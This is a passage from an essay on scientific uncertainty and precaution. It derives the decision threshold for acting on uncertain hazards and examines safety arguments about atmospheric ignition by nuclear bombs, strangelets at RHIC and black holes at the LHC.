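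Jeffrey and Levi still have defenders, who maintain that nobody has refuted either of them. One common objection is that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses because they share responsibility for what people do with the results. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz answers that scientists can give conditional advice. Suppose seismologists put the chance of a strong earthquake in the next few days at 5 per cent. They should not announce that there will be no earthquake, but they can tell residents to leave if they think being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as the trouble of leaving. Schurz cites the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. The court sentenced a group of experts to prison over the reassurance the public had received, but an appeal court cleared all but one of them.

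The defenders also worry about bias. In one comparison of drug studies, 5 per cent of manufacturer-sponsored reports were unfavourable to the drug, against 38 per cent of independent ones. The natural objection that commercial interests affected the results seems to rely on the value-free ideal. Douglas has a partial answer, because her rule against treating wishes as evidence condemns a company that hides bad results. She has a less clear answer to a company that openly demands very strong evidence of harm because it cares so much about its profits. On her view, a critic of that company would have to argue that it has the wrong values, which is a moral argument and not a scientific one.

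*Inductive risk* (Markus Dressel, 2022) takes a position between the two sides. Dressel imagines a perfectly rational scientist who puts the progress of science first, and asks how much weight she must give to other goods when choosing a model or method. He concludes that she can give them no weight, so value judgments are avoidable in principle. But when two options are equally good for science and one is better for everyone else, she should let moral values break the tie, because choosing at random would be perverse. Dressel thinks such ties are fairly common when evidence is scarce, because the probabilities are then vague.

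Dressel also takes seriously the worry that scientists may impose their own values on everyone who relies on their findings. Scientists can disclose their value judgments, but outsiders can seldom work out what a study would have concluded under different ones. Citizens' panels can make the judgments in advance, but they are slow and costly, and cannot settle hundreds of technical details. He recommends combining disclosure with panels.

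For precaution, who makes the value judgments in an actual decision matters more than whether a perfect scientist could avoid them. Nobody in this dispute denies that a person who acts on uncertain evidence has to weigh the consequences of wrongly accepting a claim against those of wrongly rejecting it.

### Deriving the threshold

Jeffrey made this comparison exact. He weighted outcomes by their probabilities, as cost-benefit analysis does, and chose the option with the higher total. In his example, someone is deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If the odds are four to one that the ice will hold, and a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, skating scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying on the shore scores 0, so it makes sense to skate.

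Suppose an official must either restrict a product or leave it alone. Let *p* be the probability that the product is hazardous. Let *F* be how much worse it is to restrict a harmless product than to leave it alone (a false alarm), and *M* how much worse it is to leave a hazardous product alone than to restrict it (a missed hazard).

If the official restricts the product, this is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*F*. If the official leaves it alone, the expected cost of error is *pM*. Restricting is better when

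*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The official should treat the hazard as real when its probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). Only the ratio of *F* to *M* matters, so nobody has to estimate either one separately. Dressel derives a formula for any scientific choice, which reduces to this one when the choice is whether to accept that a hazard exists.

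| Cost of a missed hazard, compared with a false alarm | Probability above which to act |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth as much | 95% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

As the first row shows, waiting until a hazard is 95 per cent probable makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed hazard. For most threats to health, a missed hazard is probably worse, so it is hard to justify requiring near-certainty before acting. The third row applies to Rabi's disagreement with Fermi. A 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction was enough to act on if ignoring a real one would have been more than nine times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions. Rabi had a strong case, since those precautions mainly meant delaying some papers.

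*F* and *M* each measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one. In Schurz's earthquake example, the chance is 5 per cent, and the formula gives a ratio of 19, while Schurz gives 20. Both are correct, because a family that leaves before a real earthquake still has the trouble of leaving, so the net benefit of leaving is 20 units minus 1.

The formula does not require a precise probability. If experts can say only that the chance is between 2 and 20 per cent, and the threshold is 1 per cent, the official can act without waiting for a better estimate. If the threshold lies inside the range, the formula does not settle whether to act, and it may be worth funding more research. Where nobody can give even a range, some statisticians have recommended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent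 who knows what people fear. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. Gardiner's four conditions for using maximin are one attempt at an explanation.

The threshold is harder to apply when *M* is enormous. If a missed hazard would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and hardly anyone can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred million by judgment alone. Almost any frightening story could then pass, so the threshold needs the plausibility criteria as a filter. This is also why people who face possible catastrophes look for calculations that show the probability is far lower.

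### When a study finds nothing

Manufacturers often defend a product by pointing out that a study found no significant evidence of harm. How reassuring this is depends on the study's *power*, the probability that it will detect a harm if there is one. Suppose experience suggests that 10 per cent of chemicals of a certain type are harmful, and researchers test 1,000 of them in studies with 30 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level.

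| | Significant result | No significant result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 925 chemicals with no significant result, 70 are harmful, so the study has lowered the probability of harm only from 10 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent, and an official who had good reason to restrict the chemical before the study still has good reason afterwards. Eight independent studies of this kind, all without a significant result, would be needed to bring the probability below 1 per cent. A single study with 95 per cent power and no significant result would bring it down to about 0.6 per cent.

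In the table, only 30 of the 75 chemicals with a significant result are harmful, so the probability of harm after one such study is 40 per cent. That may be ample reason for a precaution, but a newspaper that reported each of these chemicals as dangerous would be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

Even a respectable experiment like the Dow study can miss a serious risk. If the lowest dose of dioxin gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 rats at that dose developed an extra cancer, and then no statistical method could detect the effect. The same rate in a million people would mean 10,000 extra cancers. Douglas describes the apparent safe dose on this reading as a limit of detection. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore of little use to a regulator unless the researchers also state the smallest effect they could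 have detected.

### Hansson's three rules

Hansson has proposed a way for policy to use weak evidence without weakening science. In his model, data from experiments and observations pass through critical assessment into the *corpus*, roughly what a textbook could state without reservation. Researchers take its contents for granted until new data give them reason to doubt them. Because researchers guard mainly against false positives, they set high requirements for entry. The corpus is therefore reliable enough for almost any practical purpose, and most decisions can rely on it alone.

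Some decisions cannot wait for the corpus. Hansson's example is a preservative in baby food that may disturb the production of growth hormone. Most scientists think it is more likely than not that the effect exists, but the evidence is inconclusive and the corpus stays silent. A food company or government agency could still sensibly stop using the preservative. In such cases Hansson allows a direct route from data to decision that bypasses the corpus. The route starts from scientific data, so fears with no data behind them cannot use it. He combines it with three rules:

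- **Same evidence.** The studies that bear on whether the effect is real also bear on whether to act, and no others do.
- **Same judgment of strength.** A study is as strong or as weak for the regulator as it is for the scientist.
- **Different level required.** Values may determine how much evidence a practical decision needs.

Under these rules, a scientist can say that nobody has established the effect of the preservative in the baby food, and an official can remove it the same day, without contradicting each other. This is a good reply to the charge that acting without proof is unscientific. Proof in that sense is the requirement for entry to the corpus, which exists to protect future research, and there is no reason the same requirement should be right for protecting babies.

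Levi would probably agree with the model, since it separates what to believe from what to do. Jeffrey would object to the corpus, because he did not want scientists to accept any hypothesis. But the direct route meets most of his demands, since the doctor and the vet get the same assessment of the vaccine and each applies their own threshold to it.

Stamenkovic reports that Hansson later changed the model. In 2007 Hansson wanted to keep moral values out of the corpus as far as possible. In later versions, a claim must meet the standard set by the most demanding use anyone might make of it before it can enter the corpus. This concedes something to Rudner, because identifying the most demanding use requires considering how bad various mistakes would be. Stamenkovic points out that this use may be hard to identify, and that a standard this high is not the best one for less demanding uses. Jeffrey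 raised the second problem in 1956 with his example of the monkey and the child. The direct route reduces that problem, because people with less demanding purposes do not have to wait for a claim to enter the corpus.

Douglas would be only partly satisfied. The third rule gives values the role she wants for them, but the second assumes a single judgment of how strong the evidence is, made before anyone considers the consequences of error. The pathologists who voted on the rat livers had no such judgment to report. Reporting the range of counts would bring them closer to the rule, and so would stating the uncertainty along with the finding, as the philosopher Gregor Betz recommends. Researchers will still have to make some small choices without consulting anyone, so the second rule is better understood as an aim that scientists can approach than as a description of what they do.

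### Whether a low threshold distorts belief

Harris and Holm objected that giving extra weight to evidence of danger will distort people's beliefs. The objection is sound, but it applies to a practice that the second rule forbids. Changing the threshold does not change the probability, so an official who restricts a chemical with a 7.6 per cent chance of being harmful can still believe that it is probably harmless, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

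Counting only the alarming studies distorts an assessment. Suppose researchers carry out 20 independent studies of a harmless chemical, again with 30 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level. On average, one study will find an effect by chance. An assessor who starts with a 10 per cent probability that the chemical is harmful and counts only that study will reach 40 per cent. An assessor who starts at the same point and counts all 20 will reach about 0.2 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the first will restrict the chemical and the second will not. The first assessor has broken the rule about using the same evidence, and the 40 per cent estimate would be wrong whatever the threshold.

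Precautionary assessors are especially vulnerable to this error, because commissioning more studies produces more false alarms. They need to count the studies that found nothing. Companies can make the opposite mistake by publishing only the reassuring results, which breaks the same rule.

Caution can also enter twice, first in the estimate and again in the threshold for acting on it. Suppose a scientist believes that a hazard has a probability of 0.6 per cent, doubles the figure to be safe, and reports 1.2 per cent to an official whose threshold is 1 per cent. The threshold already allowed for how bad a missed hazard would be, but the official now restricts a product that the original estimate would have left unrestricted. The fisheries agency in the right whale case seems to have made a similar mistake by building caution into its scientific opinion. It could have reported its best estimate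 with the range of uncertainty, and argued separately that the possible loss of the species justified acting on a small probability. It would then have been clear whether critics were disputing the estimate or the threshold.

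## Calculations meant to rule out a catastrophe

Pessimistic assumptions distort a best estimate, but they are useful in a *bounding argument*, which deliberately uses them to show that a harm cannot exceed some limit. For example, an engineer might check that a bridge would hold with the heaviest lorries parked nose to tail in every lane, even though she doesn't expect such traffic. If the bridge passes, it will also hold on an ordinary day. If it fails, she needs a more careful calculation, because real traffic may still be safe. An assessor can therefore exaggerate every quantity without misleading anyone, provided the calculated harm is still tolerable and she calls it a limit.

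Calculations meant to rule out a harm matter most when the harm would be catastrophic, because so little evidence is then needed to justify precaution that judgment alone can't determine whether there is enough. Physicists have used such calculations to argue that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere and that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

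In the summer of 1942, at a Berkeley meeting on atomic bomb design, Edward Teller asked what the heat of an explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men decided they needed experiments to be sure.

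Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated whether the reaction could occur. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls finding it "incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading Teller and Oppenheimer.

Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, so the physicists relied on theory. Nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, and George Gamow's formula gives the small probability that two of them will get through this barrier anyway. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller had a motive to say this, since he wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, but he was right that few of the relevant facts had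 been known.

The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946. It is unclear how closely they followed the wartime work. They compared how fast fusion heats a mass of very hot air with how fast radiation cools it. The air cools because electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

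Where a quantity was uncertain, the paper followed a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". It assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, which gave each one a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres). For collisions too slow to overcome the repulsion between nuclei, it used both this constant figure and the lower one from Gamow's formula. It also assumed that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less, and that all of this energy stays where the fusion happens.

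Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It is large at low temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, and just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees) it is only about 1.6. They found this disquieting. If the true fusion rate were more than 60 per cent higher than their estimate, the gains would exceed the losses at that temperature, though they had tried hard to make the estimate too high.

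They then considered whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fragments from a fusion reaction travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a smaller fireball would lose them and go out. They calculated that heating a sphere with a radius of 57 metres to 10 MeV would take all the energy from about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, and they thought at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this. The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. A different fusion reaction produces heavier fragments that stop sooner, so a smaller fireball would be enough, but the reaction releases less energy.

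A hydrogen bomb was more worrying because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. But in a very large fireball, the light also collides with electrons on its way out and carries off more of their energy. According to the report's abstract in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, this extra cooling would protect the atmosphere even from bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

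The paper still ended by acknowledging a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way than it had modelled. It warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

### Why Bethe was more confident

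Bethe (1946) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". He published the argument that March, when Percy Bridgman and other scientists feared that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea.

These margins differ from the safety factor of 1.6 because they apply to different temperatures. LA-602 covers air at any temperature, including temperatures no bomb could produce. Bethe considered the air or water around an actual bomb, which reaches about a million degrees because the bomb's casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. The safety factor of 1.6 is for air about 100,000 times hotter. Even at the centres of stars, at about 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions between hydrogen and carbon or nitrogen take millions of years. Bethe calculated that in open water at the same temperature, the energy lost as radiation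 would be at least 10<sup>26</sup> times the energy released by the most likely reactions.

Bethe also answered the complaint that he was extrapolating beyond what anyone knew. The nuclei around a bomb move more slowly than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and he thought physicists could extrapolate to lower energies much more safely than to higher ones. The main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei are unusually likely to react. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found no prospect of a chain reaction.

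He added that if the nuclei in air or water reacted readily at these temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. But he called this only supplementary evidence, because physicists' figures for the temperatures inside stars came partly from theory. He also thought a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

### What later work found

Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to make the missing measurements. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measurements showed nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The assumption had therefore been pessimistic enough, although there was no experimental evidence to confirm this in 1946.

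In 1975 an article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory repeated the calculation with modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the laboratory's director, describes the results. The physicists assumed a nitrogen fusion rate five times what the size of the nuclei would suggest, and a 375-megaton bomb, more than seven times as powerful as any ever exploded. The reactions in the air soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton bomb and over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. The reactions added 0.006 per cent.

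Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, who were also at Livermore, then looked for the conditions under which a planet's air or water *would* burn. They concluded in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979) that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading detonation "under any circumstances". An ocean with 20 times as much deuterium as the real one might sustain one, but only if someone started it with a 20-million-megaton bomb, 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever tested. This was a better test than a larger safety factor would have been, because Weaver and Wood could say how different the world would have to be for the catastrophe to happen, and other physicists could check their answer.

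### Compton's three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the Manhattan Project put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. In her account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and the calculations gave a figure slightly below that.

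The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced this number. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. A safety factor is a ratio of two energies, and to turn it into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the physicists were to be wrong about the fusion rate or to have overlooked a process.

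Bethe disputed the figure for decades, for varying reasons. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and had kept worrying. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

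Kent thinks Compton probably gave Buck the three-in-a-million figure, since he never corrected her in print and would have had good reason to if she had made him sound reckless. If so, Compton considered that roughly the largest acceptable risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk that size would have meant about 7,000 deaths on average. But the figure is poor evidence about the danger, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the result of a calculation.

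### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999, newspapers reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together, might destroy the planet. The most discussed scenario involved *strangelets*. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down, and a strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. Nobody has ever seen one. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

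- strange matter is stable;
- some strangelets have a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei;
- collisions at RHIC can produce them;
- they survive long enough to come nearly to rest in ordinary matter;
- they then absorb nucleus after nucleus until they have consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven asked Wit Busza and three other physicists to review the danger. They had theoretical reasons to doubt each of the first three conditions. For example, a negatively charged strangelet would need more than a third of its quarks to be strange, which is unlikely because strange quarks are heavier than the others.

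The Busza group also argued from observation. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon at high energies for more than four billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its surface contains iron. If collisions like these produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. From this they derived upper limits on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten-year run. In the revised version of their report, the limits ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were.

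The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz based their estimate on exploding stars instead. Cosmic rays also collide in open space, and any strangelets they made there would eventually end up in new stars and blow them apart. Astronomers see too few stellar explosions for this to happen often, so the three physicists put the chance of a quick catastrophe at RHIC below one in 50 million.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate against both groups. He argued that scientists often dismiss a hypothesis with at best a 1 per cent chance of being right, and hardly ever take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. They have to, because science would slow down if everyone pursued every unlikely idea. But when the question is whether an experiment will destroy the Earth, he considered even a one in a million chance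 of error "alarmingly high". Kent concluded that normal scientific practice is in some respects inadequate for assessing such a risk.

Critics of precaution are partly right, since a catastrophe assessor does keep hypotheses that a working physicist would drop. But she then tests them with ordinary physics. The 1 per cent filter is a way of deciding where to spend research time, and a hypothesis too unlikely to build a career on can still be worth a month's work before someone switches on a collider.

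Kent found several ways in which the limits could fail:

- **Iron and gold.** Iron is common on the Moon, but RHIC collides gold with gold. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the survival of the Moon gives no useful limit.
- **Speed.** A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so its strangelets could be slow enough to survive.
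- **Lifetime.** Strangelets that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years could destroy the Earth, yet almost all of those made in space would decay before they reached a star.
- **Surroundings.** In space a strangelet would mostly meet hydrogen, which might make it harmless, while on Earth it would meet heavier nuclei.

Kent also thought both groups had been too quick to dismiss positively charged strangelets. These would do nothing on Earth, because ordinary nuclei would repel them, but they might start a runaway reaction inside the Sun. He pointed out that people send spacecraft towards the Sun, and that old detector parts are more likely than most objects to be on board.

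Kent did not think any of this was probable, and he said it did not affect the theoretical arguments. He objected that neither group had estimated how likely its assumptions were to be wrong. A limit of one in 50 million gives little assurance if one of the assumptions behind it has a one in 1,000 chance of being false.

### How small is small enough

In his 2003 paper Kent asked whether the limits would be reassuring even if they were valid. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the true risk were that high.

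| Source of the limit | Upper limit over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, quick catastrophe | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow catastrophe | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper limits on the risk rather than estimates of it, and Kent says the true risk may well have been zero. But he argued that a limit of one in 50 million could not be enough on its own. Multiplied by the world's population, it gives 120 deaths, and no government would have allowed RHIC to run if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". His objection would be reasonable if Kent had offered 120 as a forecast, but the multiplication seems fair as a reply to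 people who had called the limit sufficient by itself.

Some of those claims were plainly wrong. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and with a one in 50 million chance of catastrophe in each, the expected number of catastrophes is one. In the first version of their report, the Busza group derived limits of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 and said they left "a comfortable margin of error".

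Kent later guessed how good physicists could have written this. Let *q* be the chance that RHIC destroys the Earth. On the most cautious assumptions in the first version, the Moon had been through about 10,000 times as much danger as RHIC would create, so it should have suffered about 10,000*q* catastrophes. The chance of its suffering none is then

*e*<sup>−10,000*q*</sup>

If *q* is close to 1, this probability is far too small for the Moon's survival to be luck. But if *q* is one in 10,000, the probability is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is compatible with a one in 10,000 chance of one.

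After Kent's criticism, the Busza group withdrew the phrase, improved their limits tenfold, and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They relied instead on the theoretical arguments, which they had always considered sufficient. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version.

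Kent based his own limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a giant asteroid wiping out humanity, which is around 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies of something. He granted that the benefits of physics might justify a somewhat looser limit than his.

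No single argument can establish a limit like 10<sup>−15</sup>, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than that. This difficulty affects Kent's own proposal.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this difficulty into a formula. Let *X* be the event that the catastrophe happens, and *A* the condition that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so

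*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

where *P*(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. A safety report provides only *P*(*X*|*A*). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of *argument error*, meaning a mistake in the theory, model or calculation on which the conclusion rests, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if there is such a mistake. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about 1,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

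The correction is negligible for ordinary risks. Adding one in a million to an estimated 10 per cent chance of an accident makes no practical difference.

Assuming a one in 1,000 chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, and some retractions are for fraud rather than error, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The calculation by Dar and his co-authors had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 per cent. Kent's own critique overstated one of the Busza group's limits by a factor of two, which he corrected in 2015 after a reader queried it.

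Ord and colleagues divide argument errors into three kinds. A calculation error is a mistake in arithmetic or computing. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A theory error occurs when the background science is inadequate. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he did not know that radioactivity keeps it warm. A model error occurs when the science is sound but people apply it to an oversimplified picture of the situation.

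Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had left out a reaction of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were among the best nuclear physicists in the world, knew the stakes were high, and understood the relevant theory.

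Castle Bravo's yield was nearly twice the top of the predicted range. An underestimate of that size in LA-602 would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6, though not the much larger margins at the temperatures real bombs produce. But the Castle Bravo figure was a prediction, whereas LA-602 was a bounding argument that exaggerated every doubtful danger. Physicists taking that approach to Castle Bravo would have assumed that lithium-7 might react until someone showed otherwise. Castle Bravo is therefore good evidence that experts overlook processes, but weaker evidence that they do so when they are deliberately assuming the worst.

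In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument from nature used in its safety case. Even if such disasters were common and destroyed most planets, anyone left to study the question would be living on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with a model of when planets form and put the risk below 10<sup>−12</sup> per year. The experts had missed a real flaw, but correcting it did not reveal any danger. Both facts matter because the formula depends on how often arguments fail and on what happens when they do.

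### The Large Hadron Collider

People had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN built near Geneva to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, such collisions could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by a process called Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2001 two physicists had suggested using colliders to test whether it happens. Critics asked why the safety of the Earth should depend on something the experiment might be testing.

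In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. First, several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly. The second argument applies if they do not decay. Cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes on Earth, and those could be harmless while the LHC's were dangerous only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, which stable ones could not do according to current physics.

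The third argument assumes that black holes are stable and neutral. In some versions of the theory, they would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the end of its natural life. In the versions where they grow fast, cosmic rays would also have produced them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. The black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see old ones. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not quantify it.

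Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought it did not settle the matter. The first term of their formula cannot be negative, so *P*(*X*) must be at least as large as the second term, *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*). Suppose, for illustration, that society will tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, *P*(*X*) must be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Suppose also that the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is only one in 10,000. Then

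*P*(*X*|not *A*) ≤ 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−4</sup> = 0.0015

So even if the argument is wrong, the chance of disaster must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it would be too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The table shows that the result depends heavily on both suppositions. The last column uses ten deaths, roughly the most that Kent guessed people would accept from RHIC.

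| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable *P*(*X*) given a flaw, if the limit is 1,000 deaths | The same, if the limit is 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% | 0.00015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15% | 0.15% |

Nobody knows how to measure *P*(*X*|not *A*), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not make a disaster likely. For example, a bridge usually stays up even if someone finds a mistake in the proof that it will hold. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, it would have to make black holes, and they would have to be stable, stay inside the planet and grow fast. If these four conditions are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance, their combined probability is 0.01 per cent. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that is low enough for the 1,000-death column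 but not for the 10-death column.

This rough figure may be too low, because a single mistake in physicists' understanding of gravity could make several of the conditions true together. It may also be too high, because 10 per cent is a high estimate for some of them. Ord and colleagues are therefore right that the safety report did not contain everything needed for the decision, but their numbers do not show that running the LHC was wrong. They asked for further work by a group that included more than theoretical physicists, and correctly expected the LHC to start without that work.

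### Whether the doubt ever ends

An obvious objection is that every argument might be flawed, including any new argument made to support an old one. If a small chance of error is always enough to prevent a catastrophe from being ruled out, no calculation can ever rule one out, and the assessor can demand more work forever. This would justify the complaint that precautionary claims are impossible to refute.

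Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of error never reaches zero, but reply that independent arguments can make it very small. If two arguments for safety each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A third such argument would bring it to one in a billion. The assessor can stop adding arguments when the chance that all of them are flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if they are, is small enough given the stakes.

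This works only to the extent that the arguments are independent. Suppose one in ten of the possible flaws lies in an assumption that the two arguments share. The chance that both fail is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before, and adding more arguments with the same assumption will hardly reduce it. Kent raised this problem about RHIC. Some physicists had told him that theory and observation together were reassuring even if neither was enough alone, but the limits from the Moon and the stars depend on theory too. If physicists are wrong about how strangelets behave, they may also be wrong about what cosmic rays should have done to the Moon.

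Doubt about whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere did shrink. In 1942 there was one quick calculation and no data on nitrogen fusion. By 1979, physicists had several reasons for thinking the atmosphere was safe, and these did not all depend on the same facts. Hot air loses energy faster than fusion can replace it. No bomb can heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere, which would be true even if the calculation of energy losses were wrong. Experimenters had measured the fusion rate and found it lower than theorists had assumed. Weapons designers had also learned how hard it is to start fusion even in deuterium, which is far easier to ignite than nitrogen. Bethe's "no chance whatever" still depended on all these reasons being sound, but it is hard to think of a single mistake that would invalidate all of them.

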